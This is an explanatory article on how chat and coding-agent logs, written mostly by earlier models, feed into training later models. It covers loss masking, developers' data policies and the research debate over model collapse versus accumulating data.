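# Training Language Models on User Logs Written Largely by Earlier Models

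## How one model's text reaches the next model's training

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developer trains it on a large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next token well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer people. When people use them, the developer can keep a conversation log, which contains the user's messages, the model's answers and the output of any software the model operated. Several of the largest developers now use these logs to train new models.

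People wrote most of the books, web pages and code that early language models learned from. A model writes most of the words in a conversation log, so a developer who trains a new model on logs may be training it partly on an older model's output. Recycled text is text that passes from an earlier model into the training of a later one. A generation is one cycle in which a developer trains a model, deploys it, logs its conversations and uses them to train the next model. A self-consuming loop is several generations in a row.

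Some researchers expect each generation of models in such a loop to lose quality or variety. Others expect improvement, because users and developers keep good answers and discard bad ones. Much of the dispute concerns the tails of a model's output, meaning the words, facts, styles and answers it rarely produces. Suppose a model gives a correct but unusual answer once in 10,000 replies to a question. A log of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of not containing that answer, and a successor that learned about the question only from that log would then have no example of it. Fresh data, meaning text or labels from outside the loop, could restore the answer. How much this matters depends on which parts of a log the next model learns to reproduce.

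### Who wrote what in a log

In an invented example, a tenant wants a firm but polite reply to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types a 30-token instruction and pastes in the landlord's last email, which is 150 tokens long. The model writes a 220-token draft. She types another 15 tokens, asking for a shorter version and pointing out that the boiler failed on the 3rd, not the 5th. The model writes a second draft of 120 tokens, and she copies it and closes the window.

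The log now holds 535 tokens. The tenant typed 45 of them (about 8%) and pasted another 150 (28%), which appear in the user's half of the log although the landlord or the landlord's chatbot wrote them. The model wrote the remaining 340 (about 64%).

Real chat logs look similar. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave members of the public free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. They collected a little over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They also calculated the average number of tokens per turn for users and for models, both in their own data and in older collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million real conversations, and ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to post. The last column below is one average divided by the other.

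| Log | User's tokens per turn | Chatbot's tokens per turn | Chatbot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 296 | 441 | 60% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 216 | 76% |
| ShareGPT | 94 | 348 | 79% |

The standard deviation on the user's side of WildChat is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean, so a few very long prompts (presumably pasted documents) raise the average. The typical WildChat exchange is probably more than 60% model-written. In LMSYS-Chat-1M the very long entries are on the chatbot's side, so the average may overstate the model's share of a typical exchange. All three datasets are chat logs from 2023 and 2024, and WildChat's users had found a free, anonymous website. In a sample of 1,000 of their conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or general assistance and under 7% were about code. A paid product in 2026 will have a different mix of requests.

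Users also copy some of their messages from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found people using prompts to trick the chatbot into giving forbidden answers, and many of these prompts were exact copies of text circulating online. One appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

The chatbot's half of the logs also comes from more than one model. WildChat contains answers from six versions of OpenAI's models, with the GPT-3.5 family accounting for 76% of the conversations and the GPT-4 family for the rest. A developer who trains on a year of logs is likewise training on text from several earlier models.

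Chatbots of this kind receive the whole conversation so far with every new request. When the tenant asked for a shorter letter, the model received 415 tokens, 220 of which were its own first draft. Zhao and colleagues started with 2.7 million single-turn records, each including its earlier history, and matched them by content, internet address and browser details to recover about 1.05 million conversations. Roughly 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, so training on the unmatched records would give the new model the early answers in those conversations more than once.

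Coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands through tool calls, produce a different kind of log. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. By September 2026 the collection held over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt. It held 11.6 million logged events in total, around fifty per prompt, including progress messages, tool outputs and, for more than 6,600 sessions, traces of the model's reasoning.

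Agent logs also contain text from tools. The model writes a command, and a compiler, a test suite or a file on disk supplies the reply. A failing test gives information from outside the model, but a file that the agent opens may be one it wrote itself earlier. Models can write instructions too. In 48% of the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. Counts of events can't be converted into shares of tokens, since a command may take a dozen tokens and its result several thousand. It would be a mistake to apply the chat logs' figures of 60% or 79% to agents. How much new information agent logs hold depends a good deal on what users do with the code afterwards, including the large part that they never commit.

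### From log to training target

Zhao and colleagues describe three phases of typical chatbot training. The developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text, then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce example answers. In an optional third phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and the training program rewards the ones that people would prefer. A log can be used in any phase, and what happens to the earlier model's text depends heavily on which one.

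The most direct use is supervised fine-tuning on the logged answers themselves. The tenant's conversation becomes an example, and the next model learns to write what the last one wrote. Developers usually apply loss masking here. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce: for each token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Masking multiplies each of these penalties by one or zero:

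L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and mₜ is its mask. Tokens with a mask of one are training targets, which the model learns to reproduce. Tokens with a mask of zero are context, so they influence the model's later predictions, but it is not trained to produce them.

The usual setting for chat is one on the assistant's tokens and zero on everything else. Applied to the tenant's log, that makes targets of the two drafts and of nothing more. The old model wrote 64% of the log and 100% of the targets. By the same reasoning the differences in the table above stop mattering, because WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT would all supply targets that come entirely from chatbots. (The same rule normally covers agents: commands are targets, and the results that tools return are context.)

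The tenant still contributes something. She supplied the right date and the second draft repeats it, so her correction enters the targets in the model's words. A developer might also mask the first draft and keep only the second, assuming she was content with it.

A second option is to keep the requests and discard the answers. A newer model, or the same model with more time to think, writes fresh replies to what the tenant asked, and those replies become the targets. The targets are still machine-written, so the developer may still be recycling model text, but from the model that writes the new replies instead of from the log. A follow-up request such as "Shorter" can't be understood without the draft it refers to, so the developer has to keep that draft as masked context or drop the follow-up. Reinforcement learning can use requests in the same way, with the model in training writing all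 the answers.

People can write the new answers too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read a subset of conversations with Gemini, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses these suggestions to improve later responses. The suggestions are new data, and the log is used only to find where they are needed.

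One model's text can also reach the next model's training through user ratings, which are used to train a reward model. This separate model takes an answer and outputs a number that estimates how much people would like it. It learns from people's choices between answers. For example, the tenant might have seen two drafts and picked draft a over draft b. A common loss for such a pair is −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes the difference into the range from zero to one. The loss falls as the chosen draft's score rises above the other's. The reward model learns from the tenant's choice, and no model learns to reproduce either draft. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

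The old model still has some influence, because it wrote both drafts and so the reward model is trained only on the kinds of answer the old model would give. Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot itself to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, so the logged answer is again close to being a target.

Finally, a developer can put whole transcripts into pretraining. Pretraining normally uses no loss mask, so the model learns to predict what the tenant and the landlord wrote as well as both drafts. This is the only case in which model-written text makes up the same share of the transcripts' training targets as it does of the log, though the transcripts would be mixed with a much larger amount of other text.

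| Use of the tenant's log | What becomes a target | Old model's share of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all logged answers | 340 tokens, both drafts | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the last answer only | 120 tokens, the second draft | 100% |
| Requests kept, old answers replaced | the new answers | 0% |
| Training a reward model | no text, only the verdict | none |
| Whole transcript in pretraining | all 535 tokens | 64% |

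A log can also be used for purposes other than training a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues, for example, set aside 14,743 of their conversations to build a test for other models. Filtering also changes what a log contains before it is used. In WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns as toxic, and a developer who used the raw log as training targets would also teach the next model to write those turns.

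### Recycling and learning from a stronger model

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the raw log, with results that at first appear to support reusing model-written text. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta that had not yet been trained to chat, for three passes over the WildChat conversations collected up to 16 July 2023. They copied the training set-up of Vicuna, an earlier open chatbot. Vicuna's published code excludes the user's turns from the training targets, so OpenAI's models wrote all the text that the new model was trained to predict. They tested this model, WildLlama, on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten.

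WildLlama scored 6.35, compared with 6.26 for Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own chat version of the same model, and 6.13 for Vicuna. The margin over Llama-2 Chat is tiny for a test of this size. WildLlama did better on the first part of each question (6.80 against 6.41) but worse on the follow-up (5.90 against 6.12). Training the base model on an uncurated log was still enough to produce a chatbot that scored about as well as Meta's.

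WildLlama, however, was distilled from much stronger models rather than trained on the output of its own predecessors. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 on the same test and GPT-4 scored 8.99, both well above WildLlama. A student that much weaker than its teachers can gain from almost any competent answer in the log, because it could not have written most of them itself.

A developer who trains on its own logs is in a different position. If the new model starts as an exact copy of the old one and trains on a very large, unfiltered sample of the old one's answers, the training does not change it on average, because its predictions already minimise the loss on those answers. Any change must come from random variation in a finite sample, the choice of which answers to keep, what users added, or the settings the product uses to sample answers. In practice the new model is rarely an exact copy, and a larger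 successor may start out stronger than the model that produced the logs. WildLlama provides no evidence about that case either.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also treat recycling and distillation differently. They allow OpenAI to develop and improve its services using "Content", which they define as the user's input and the model's output together, but they forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

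### What developers may use, and what they disclose

Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its policy on training with user data in August 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. Anthropic keeps their data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. The change does not apply to business customers or API users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out and noted that it applies to both input and output. In its *Data policies* for Claude Code, Anthropic goes beyond saying it may use data from these accounts and writes that it "will train new models" on the data when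 the setting is on.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), dated 16 March, later clarified that the usable data include the entire related conversation but exclude raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the chat. The landlord's email would therefore be included if the tenant had pasted it into the chat, but not if Claude had fetched it from her Drive. In the second case, the letter that Claude wrote from the email would presumably still be included. The rule is meant to protect privacy, but it also removes some of the text that no Claude model wrote and so raises the model's share of what is left.

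Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, has also used data from its coding assistant, Copilot, for training. The data includes inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context from Free, Pro and Pro+ users who have not opted out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub specifically lists outputs that the user accepted or modified, which is the most explicit reference to model-written text in any of these policies. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* describes the matching licence, which lets GitHub and its affiliates train on suggestions as well as prompts. Since Copilot also offers models from other companies, some of the logged outputs will be text from those companies' models, and training on them would be nearer to distillation than to recycling.

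GitHub is also the only company here to report a result. It had spent the previous year training on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it credits this with "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gave no figures and did not say whether Copilot's earlier suggestions served as training targets or only as context.

OpenAI wrote in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March, that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation attached to it. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

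Google's May 2026 notice covers the text that Gemini generates and its "model thinking steps", and Google uses saved activity to train generative models. At that time, users could stop this only by turning off the setting that also saved their chat history. Google has since begun to separate the two controls, according to UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. Training stays on unless the user turns it off. Defaults are similar across the industry. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that Microsoft and xAI also train on consumer data by default, as does Meta, which gives users in the United States no way to opt out.

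All of these documents establish that companies may train on logs that include model output, and some establish that companies do. None of them specifies which tokens become training targets. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* comes closest to describing a pipeline. It names pretraining and post-training as stages, and its list of sources includes material that users provide or generate and the work of human trainers. It also mentions a growing use of synthetic data, meaning text that models write specifically for training. But it does not say which sources are used in which stage, only that different types of information may serve different purposes.

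The policies also omit what share of the whole training mix comes from logs, how the company decides which logged answers to keep, and how many generations of model output have already been reused in training. Two companies could publish identical privacy policies even if one fine-tunes on logged answers and the other uses its logs only to train a reward model. Every target the first company takes from its logs would be recycled text, while the second would take no such targets from its logs.

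## The view that recycling degrades models

Some researchers expect a developer to get a worse model if it fine-tunes its next model on every answer in its logs, good or bad, and on nothing else. The best case for their view starts from a short algebraic proof that such training does not, on average, change an exact copy of the old model. Sampling noise, the product's settings and imperfect fitting can still change the copy, but none of them adds new facts about the world.

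### Why a model's own samples teach it nothing

Write p(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. Training on a logged answer moves the model's internal numbers along the gradient ∇ log p(y|x), the direction that raises the probability of that answer fastest. If the model itself wrote the answers, the average direction over all of them is

E[∇ log p(y|x)] = Σ_y p(y|x) · ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x) = Σ_y ∇p(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

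The gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so the probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of the total probability of all possible answers. That total is one for any parameter values, so its gradient is zero.

For example, a model might open letters with "Dear" 60% of the time and "Hello" 40% of the time, using a single number z, the logarithm of the odds of "Dear", to choose between them. Each logged "Dear" pushes z up by 0.4, and each logged "Hello" pushes it down by 0.6. The upward pushes are smaller but more frequent, so the average change in z is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

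*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a direct test. The experimenters trained a language model on its own output for several rounds and tracked its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible continuations. When each round was a single pass over exact samples, entropy barely changed, going from 0.292 in round 0 to 0.296 in round 4. Entropy fell steadily in their standard set-up, where each round was two passes over answers sampled with the least likely tokens excluded.

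Recycled logs also have no obvious source of new knowledge. If we set aside what users type, the old model's answers depend on the world only through what that model already contained. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, then implies that a model trained only on those answers can't hold more information about the world than the old model did. It may still score better on a test if it learns to use that information more reliably.

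*Phantom Gains* (2026) gives some support for the ceiling. The study compared several kinds of self-training, including fine-tuning on answers that agreed with the model's own majority vote. On problems the base model had never solved, no kind of self-training produced more than one correct answer in 128 attempts. Answers from an outside teacher brought further improvement on problems the base model seldom solved.

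The algebra applies only while the model in training is the one that wrote the answers. If an older model with probabilities q wrote them, the average loss is H(q) + KL(q‖p). The first term is the old model's entropy, which training can't change. The second measures how far the new model's predictions are from the old one's. Training shrinks this term, so the new model moves towards the old one on the kinds of request in the log. This was good for WildLlama, whose teachers were much stronger. But if a company's new base model is already better than the chatbot that produced its logs, training on them would move the new model towards a weaker one.

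### How noise, settings and bad fits do harm

Real logs are finite, so they can miss rare phrases. A phrase that a model uses in one answer out of 1,000 is missing from a log of 1,000 answers with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model fitted to raw counts then gives the phrase a probability of zero and never writes it again, so it can't reappear in later logs. A phrase that survives the first round has a new, random frequency and can be lost in the same way in the next. If every log has 1,000 answers, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many such loops doesn't change, because it becomes more common in the few where it survives.

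Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 100 times should last about ten times as long as one that occurred ten times.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact result for the loss of variety in a model that estimates next-token probabilities from n samples, draws n new samples from that estimate, and repeats the process on the new samples. The chance that two independent draws from the model differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round, until only one token is left. The probability that a given token is the last one left equals its starting probability, so if "Dear" starts at 60% and "Hello" at 40%, 60% of such loops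 would end with only "Dear" and 40% with only "Hello".

In this formula, n is the number of samples for one context, or stretch of preceding text. A log may contain a billion tokens and still contain only one answer to a given question. Seddik and colleagues conclude that collapse in any one context could happen fairly quickly. But their model treats every context separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one context to similar ones. Fine-tuning also starts from a network that has already learned the rare phrase. Both differences should slow collapse considerably.

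The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of an answer. Suppose the lengths follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), and each round refits it by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the previous curve. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own mean, so it underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After n rounds the expected variance is 0.99^n of the original, or about 37% at n = 100. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

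Using an unbiased estimate of the variance removes the 1% error but does not prevent the collapse. Each round still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the product of many such factors tends to zero even when their average is one.

If a product's log holds a million independent samples of something common, sampling noise removes about a thousandth of one percent of its variance over ten generations. It seriously threatens only things that are rare relative to the size of the log, which is why this view emphasizes the tails of the distribution.

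Sampling settings are a different matter, because a bigger log does not dilute their effect. Many systems apply a temperature before choosing each token: they raise the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one. A temperature below one favours whatever was already likely. If the next model learns the resulting log perfectly and the product samples from that model at the same temperature, the shift compounds. At T = 0.8 the greeting develops like this:

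| Round | "Dear" | "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

This can happen even if nobody prefers "Dear". An answer that starts with a 1% chance against a single competitor has less than a one-in-a-million chance after five rounds. The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't correct for the sampling temperature, and the drift disappears at T = 1.

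Other settings remove the tail outright. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* points out that this truncation reinforces itself, because a model with sharper predictions needs fewer tokens to reach 95%. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list low temperatures and tight top-p limits among the choices that remove rare events from the next training set.

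Imperfect fitting is a separate source of harm. A log usually has one answer per prompt, and training on it for several passes pulls the new model towards that answer instead of the full range the old model could have produced. A bad fit can also assign probability to text that the old model would almost never have produced. Sampling noise and low temperatures only reweight the old model's possible outputs, so fitting errors are the most likely source of new nonsense.

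*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions from training on self-generated data as forgetting by definition. The paper itself calls this explanation tautological. The definition would also include a model becoming more accurate by giving its best answer more often, so it can't be used to determine whether recycling makes a model less useful.

### The experiments that made the case

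Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named model collapse and gave its best-known definition in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define it as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models learn a distorted picture of reality. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

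Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical approximation error, which they regard as the main one, comes from finite samples. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data. The errors can compound or partly cancel, and a more expressive model may reproduce the true distribution better or copy the noise more closely. Shumailov and colleagues proved that collapse is certain in the simplest settings, including a Gaussian with unbiased estimates, if each generation trains only on the output of the one before.

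Their language-model experiment used OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They cut WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them. Prompted with each block, the fine-tuned model generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, always taking the prompts from the real articles. They continued for nine generations, with five runs.

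Shumailov and colleagues measured the damage in perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning OPT-125M on real articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34.

When later generations saw no original data, they lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These are presumably increases over the original fine-tuned model's 34, not scores, because Shumailov and colleagues plot the models on a scale from 35 to 60. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor, and the plot's scale runs from 32 to 42. The 10% may not explain the whole difference, because the models without original data trained for five passes and those with it trained for ten. Even the worst models stayed far below the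 115 measured before fine-tuning, so they had kept much of what the original fine-tuning taught them about Wikipedia text.

Later generations wrote more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as expected from the temperature example. They also wrote some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but recognisable paragraph on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

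The models wrote their text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable full one it finds. This favours likely text far more strongly than sampling at a temperature of 0.8 does, and it doesn't fit any of the three errors the paper lists. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm of finite samples from the harm of beam search. Entropy stayed flat over exact samples in the later test, so beam search may well have caused much of the harm.

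To test whether repeated phrases caused the degradation, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition during generation. Perplexity doubled compared with the original. But the penalty itself distorts the output by forcing the model into less probable continuations.

Before that paper appeared in *Nature*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf had found a way to measure correctness exactly (*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, 2023). They trained a small model of 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". They then had the model generate 10,000 new expressions at temperature 0.8 and trained a new model from scratch on those. They ran this loop for 50 generations.

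The first model got about 80% of its expressions right, and by generation 6 every expression was true. But diversity fell from the start. Briesch and colleagues measured it as the average share of tokens that must be edited to turn one expression into another. The number of distinct expressions held steady until about generation 10, then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and to one by generation 39. A developer who watched only correctness, or who counted distinct outputs, would have noticed the problem late.

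A second experiment explains the early gain in correctness as the loop amplifying whichever kind of expression was in the majority, rather than as a benefit of recycling. When Briesch and colleagues repeated the first ten generations with training data that contained only false expressions, the output became entirely false. With an even mixture, two of five runs stayed balanced, two drifted towards True and one towards False. By the temperature arithmetic above, an 80/20 split would reach about 99/1 after five more rounds. This is close to what happened, although temperature acts on single tokens and not on the truth of whole expressions. For a chatbot, this amplification would mean fewer errors on questions that it usually gets right and more on those it usually gets wrong.

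Fresh data slowed the loss of diversity. When the training set grew each generation, diversity fell over 50 generations by about 36% with no fresh expressions, 22% when a tenth of the additions were fresh and 11% when a quarter were. Briesch and colleagues expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every version, but their runs do not show this. They ran each main configuration only once.

Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, tested a much tighter loop, in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote a short text, trained on it and immediately wrote the next. In one run, the model was repeating whole sentences by step 50 and producing near-identical lines about software releases by step 100. Herel and Mikolov stopped the run at step 133. By then the model's loss on its own output had fallen almost to zero, while its loss on real text had risen. Collapse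 came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models, across sizes from 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence about unstable training than about training on product logs, which can contain millions of conversations. GPT-2 trained on one sample at a time, so updates that would cancel out on average had little chance to do so before the model generated its next text. It also sampled at temperature 0.8 from its 500 most likely tokens, which biased every update in the same direction.

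### Which assumptions fail for product logs

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has narrowed the conclusions they support. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for a company's logs.

| Assumption | Does it hold for product logs? |
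|---|---|
| Nobody selects among the answers | Usually not: users rate and developers filter |
| New data replace the old | Not for the whole training mix, possibly for a fine-tuning set |
| The models are small | No |
| Nothing enters from outside the loop | Only in part: users, files and tools add text |
| Sampling favours likely answers | Possibly, depending on the product |
| The loop runs for dozens of generations | Unlikely so far |

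The most criticized assumption is that new data replaces old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objected that developers add new data to old, which changes the outcome, though Xie and Hu cite work in which even a small share of synthetic data did damage. Seddik and colleagues themselves describe training only on synthetic data as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Keeping only the better answers also works like a reward, so the algebra that gives an average push of zero no longer applies.

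The models in these studies were small, but larger models may be no less vulnerable. In Herel and Mikolov's experiment the larger models collapsed sooner, and Xie and Hu report that larger generative models are more prone to the problem. But nobody in these studies trained a model close to the size of current commercial ones, so the trend could stop or reverse well before that size.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) challenges the claim that unfiltered self-training can't help. It uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives extra material about each problem, such as a generated answer and the reasoning behind it, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions. Without filtering, the student beat the base model by 5.2 points. This is consistent with the algebra because the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, so the average update is not zero.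 The result shows that a developer can get something useful from unfiltered machine-written answers without training the model to imitate them.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the candidate answers did much worse in the same study. When the experimenters replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, it scored 4.4 points below the base model, while the student with the teacher scored 3.3 points above it. By subtraction, ordinary fine-tuning had been about 1.3 points above the base model before the replacement. Imitation can therefore produce a small gain, but the gain disappears if enough of the answers are wrong.

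Complete collapse therefore looks unlikely for a company that keeps its old data and trains a few generations with some care. Slower damage is more plausible. A product that samples at a low temperature tilts every log towards its model's most common answers, and a standard test would tend to reward this as long as those answers are right. The damage could also be uneven, so that a reader who judged a model by its prose would miss its loss of factual accuracy. *SynthSentry* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, describes language models whose fluency and factual accuracy diverge under recursive training, and code models that also degrade.

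Shumailov and colleagues were mainly worried about generated text on the web, and they expect that as it spreads, "data about human interactions with LLMs will be increasingly valuable". In the tenant's log, only the 45 tokens she typed fit this description, and the usual loss mask leaves them out of the targets.

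## The view that mixing in other data prevents the damage

The worst results in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment came from models trained only on their predecessors' output, but developers seldom discard their older data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which compares two training regimes. In the replace regime, each new model trains only on the previous model's output. In the accumulate regime, it trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model.

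### What keeping old data does to the error

The proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding the results. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples whose labels (the numbers to be predicted) contain random noise. It then relabels the same T examples, with new noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those labels.

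If each generation's data replace the earlier data, the weights of generation n are ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ, where eₙ is the error that the new noise adds. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and after n generations the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

If data accumulate, generation n learns from n batches of equal size. The first n − 1 batches alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ again, and the newest batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Fitting all of them together gives the average:

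ŵₙ = [(n − 1) · ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

When data accumulate, the new noise at generation n is scaled by 1/n, so its contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/n². The total error is therefore the first model's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. At generation 10, the error is 1.55 times the first model's if data accumulate, and 10 times if each generation's data replace the earlier data.

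The same algebra covers some cases closer to what a company might do with its logs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the formulas for the first, second and fourth rows below, and the third follows from the same averaging.

| What generation 10 learns from | Error relative to generation 1 |
|---|---|
| The latest model's labels | 10 |
| The latest model's labels, in a set that grows by T every generation | 2.9 |
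| Every model's labels, without the original ones | 2.5 |
| Every model's labels and the original ones | 1.55 |
| The original labels only | 1 |

In this simple setting, accumulating data limits the harm from recycled labels, but the labels never help, and a developer would do better to leave them out. Most of the protection remains even if the original data is lost, as long as the developer keeps every older batch. This is encouraging for a company with a long archive of logs, though privacy rules, such as Anthropic's five-year limit, may prevent it from keeping them all. If a company kept only the last five generations of labels, the error would again grow without limit, by about a ninth of the first model's error per generation.

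A growing product has some protection even without an archive. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), errors can stay bounded in a purely synthetic loop if the dataset grows fast enough. When the estimation errors are random, it is enough for the dataset to grow slightly faster than the generation number, reaching a little over ten times its original size by generation 10. When the estimation method is strongly biased, the dataset needs to grow slightly faster than the square of the generation number, reaching over a hundred times its original size by the same point.

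Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and three Llama 2 models with 12 to 125 million. Each generation wrote as much text as the original collection contained. Replacing the earlier data with this text raised the loss on held-out stories at every model size and sampling temperature, while adding it to the earlier data left the loss the same or lower. When they trained only on synthetic stories but used a set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

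The theory predicts a small rise in error when data accumulates, and these results look better than that. Longer training may explain part of the difference, because each model made one pass over a larger dataset than the last and so took more training steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in this experiment, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the data a loop started from, whether or not humans wrote it.

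Average loss is a poor measure of the tails of a distribution, and an image experiment in the same paper gives some reason to worry about them. The models learned to generate faces from 200,000 photographs. With accumulated data, they still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. Their test error also rose slowly instead of staying flat.

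### Which kind of collapse does this prevent?

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Three concern the average loss on real data: a sharp increase, any increase, or an increase without limit. Four concern the output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories merge or disappear, the tails of the distribution disappear, or the models produce material unlike anything in the original data. The eighth is a change in how quickly performance improves as the training set grows.

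Under accumulation, the regression error rises by up to 64% and then stops. This is collapse if the term covers any increase in error, but not if the error has to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar disagreement over an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse, and Gerstgrasser's group cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids it.

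Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions depend on conditions that developers don't create. They say that in actual pretraining, computing power, data quantity and data quality have all been rising, and synthetic text accumulates alongside real text even as the real share falls. They expect that under these conditions average loss will not grow catastrophically or diverge. They do expect models to lose some of the tails of the real data and some whole categories of it, and they leave open how much and how fast.

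They also estimate that, in a simple model that counts outcomes and resamples them, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. By this estimate, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. The estimate treats all text as one pool, whereas Seddik and colleagues counted the samples for each context separately.

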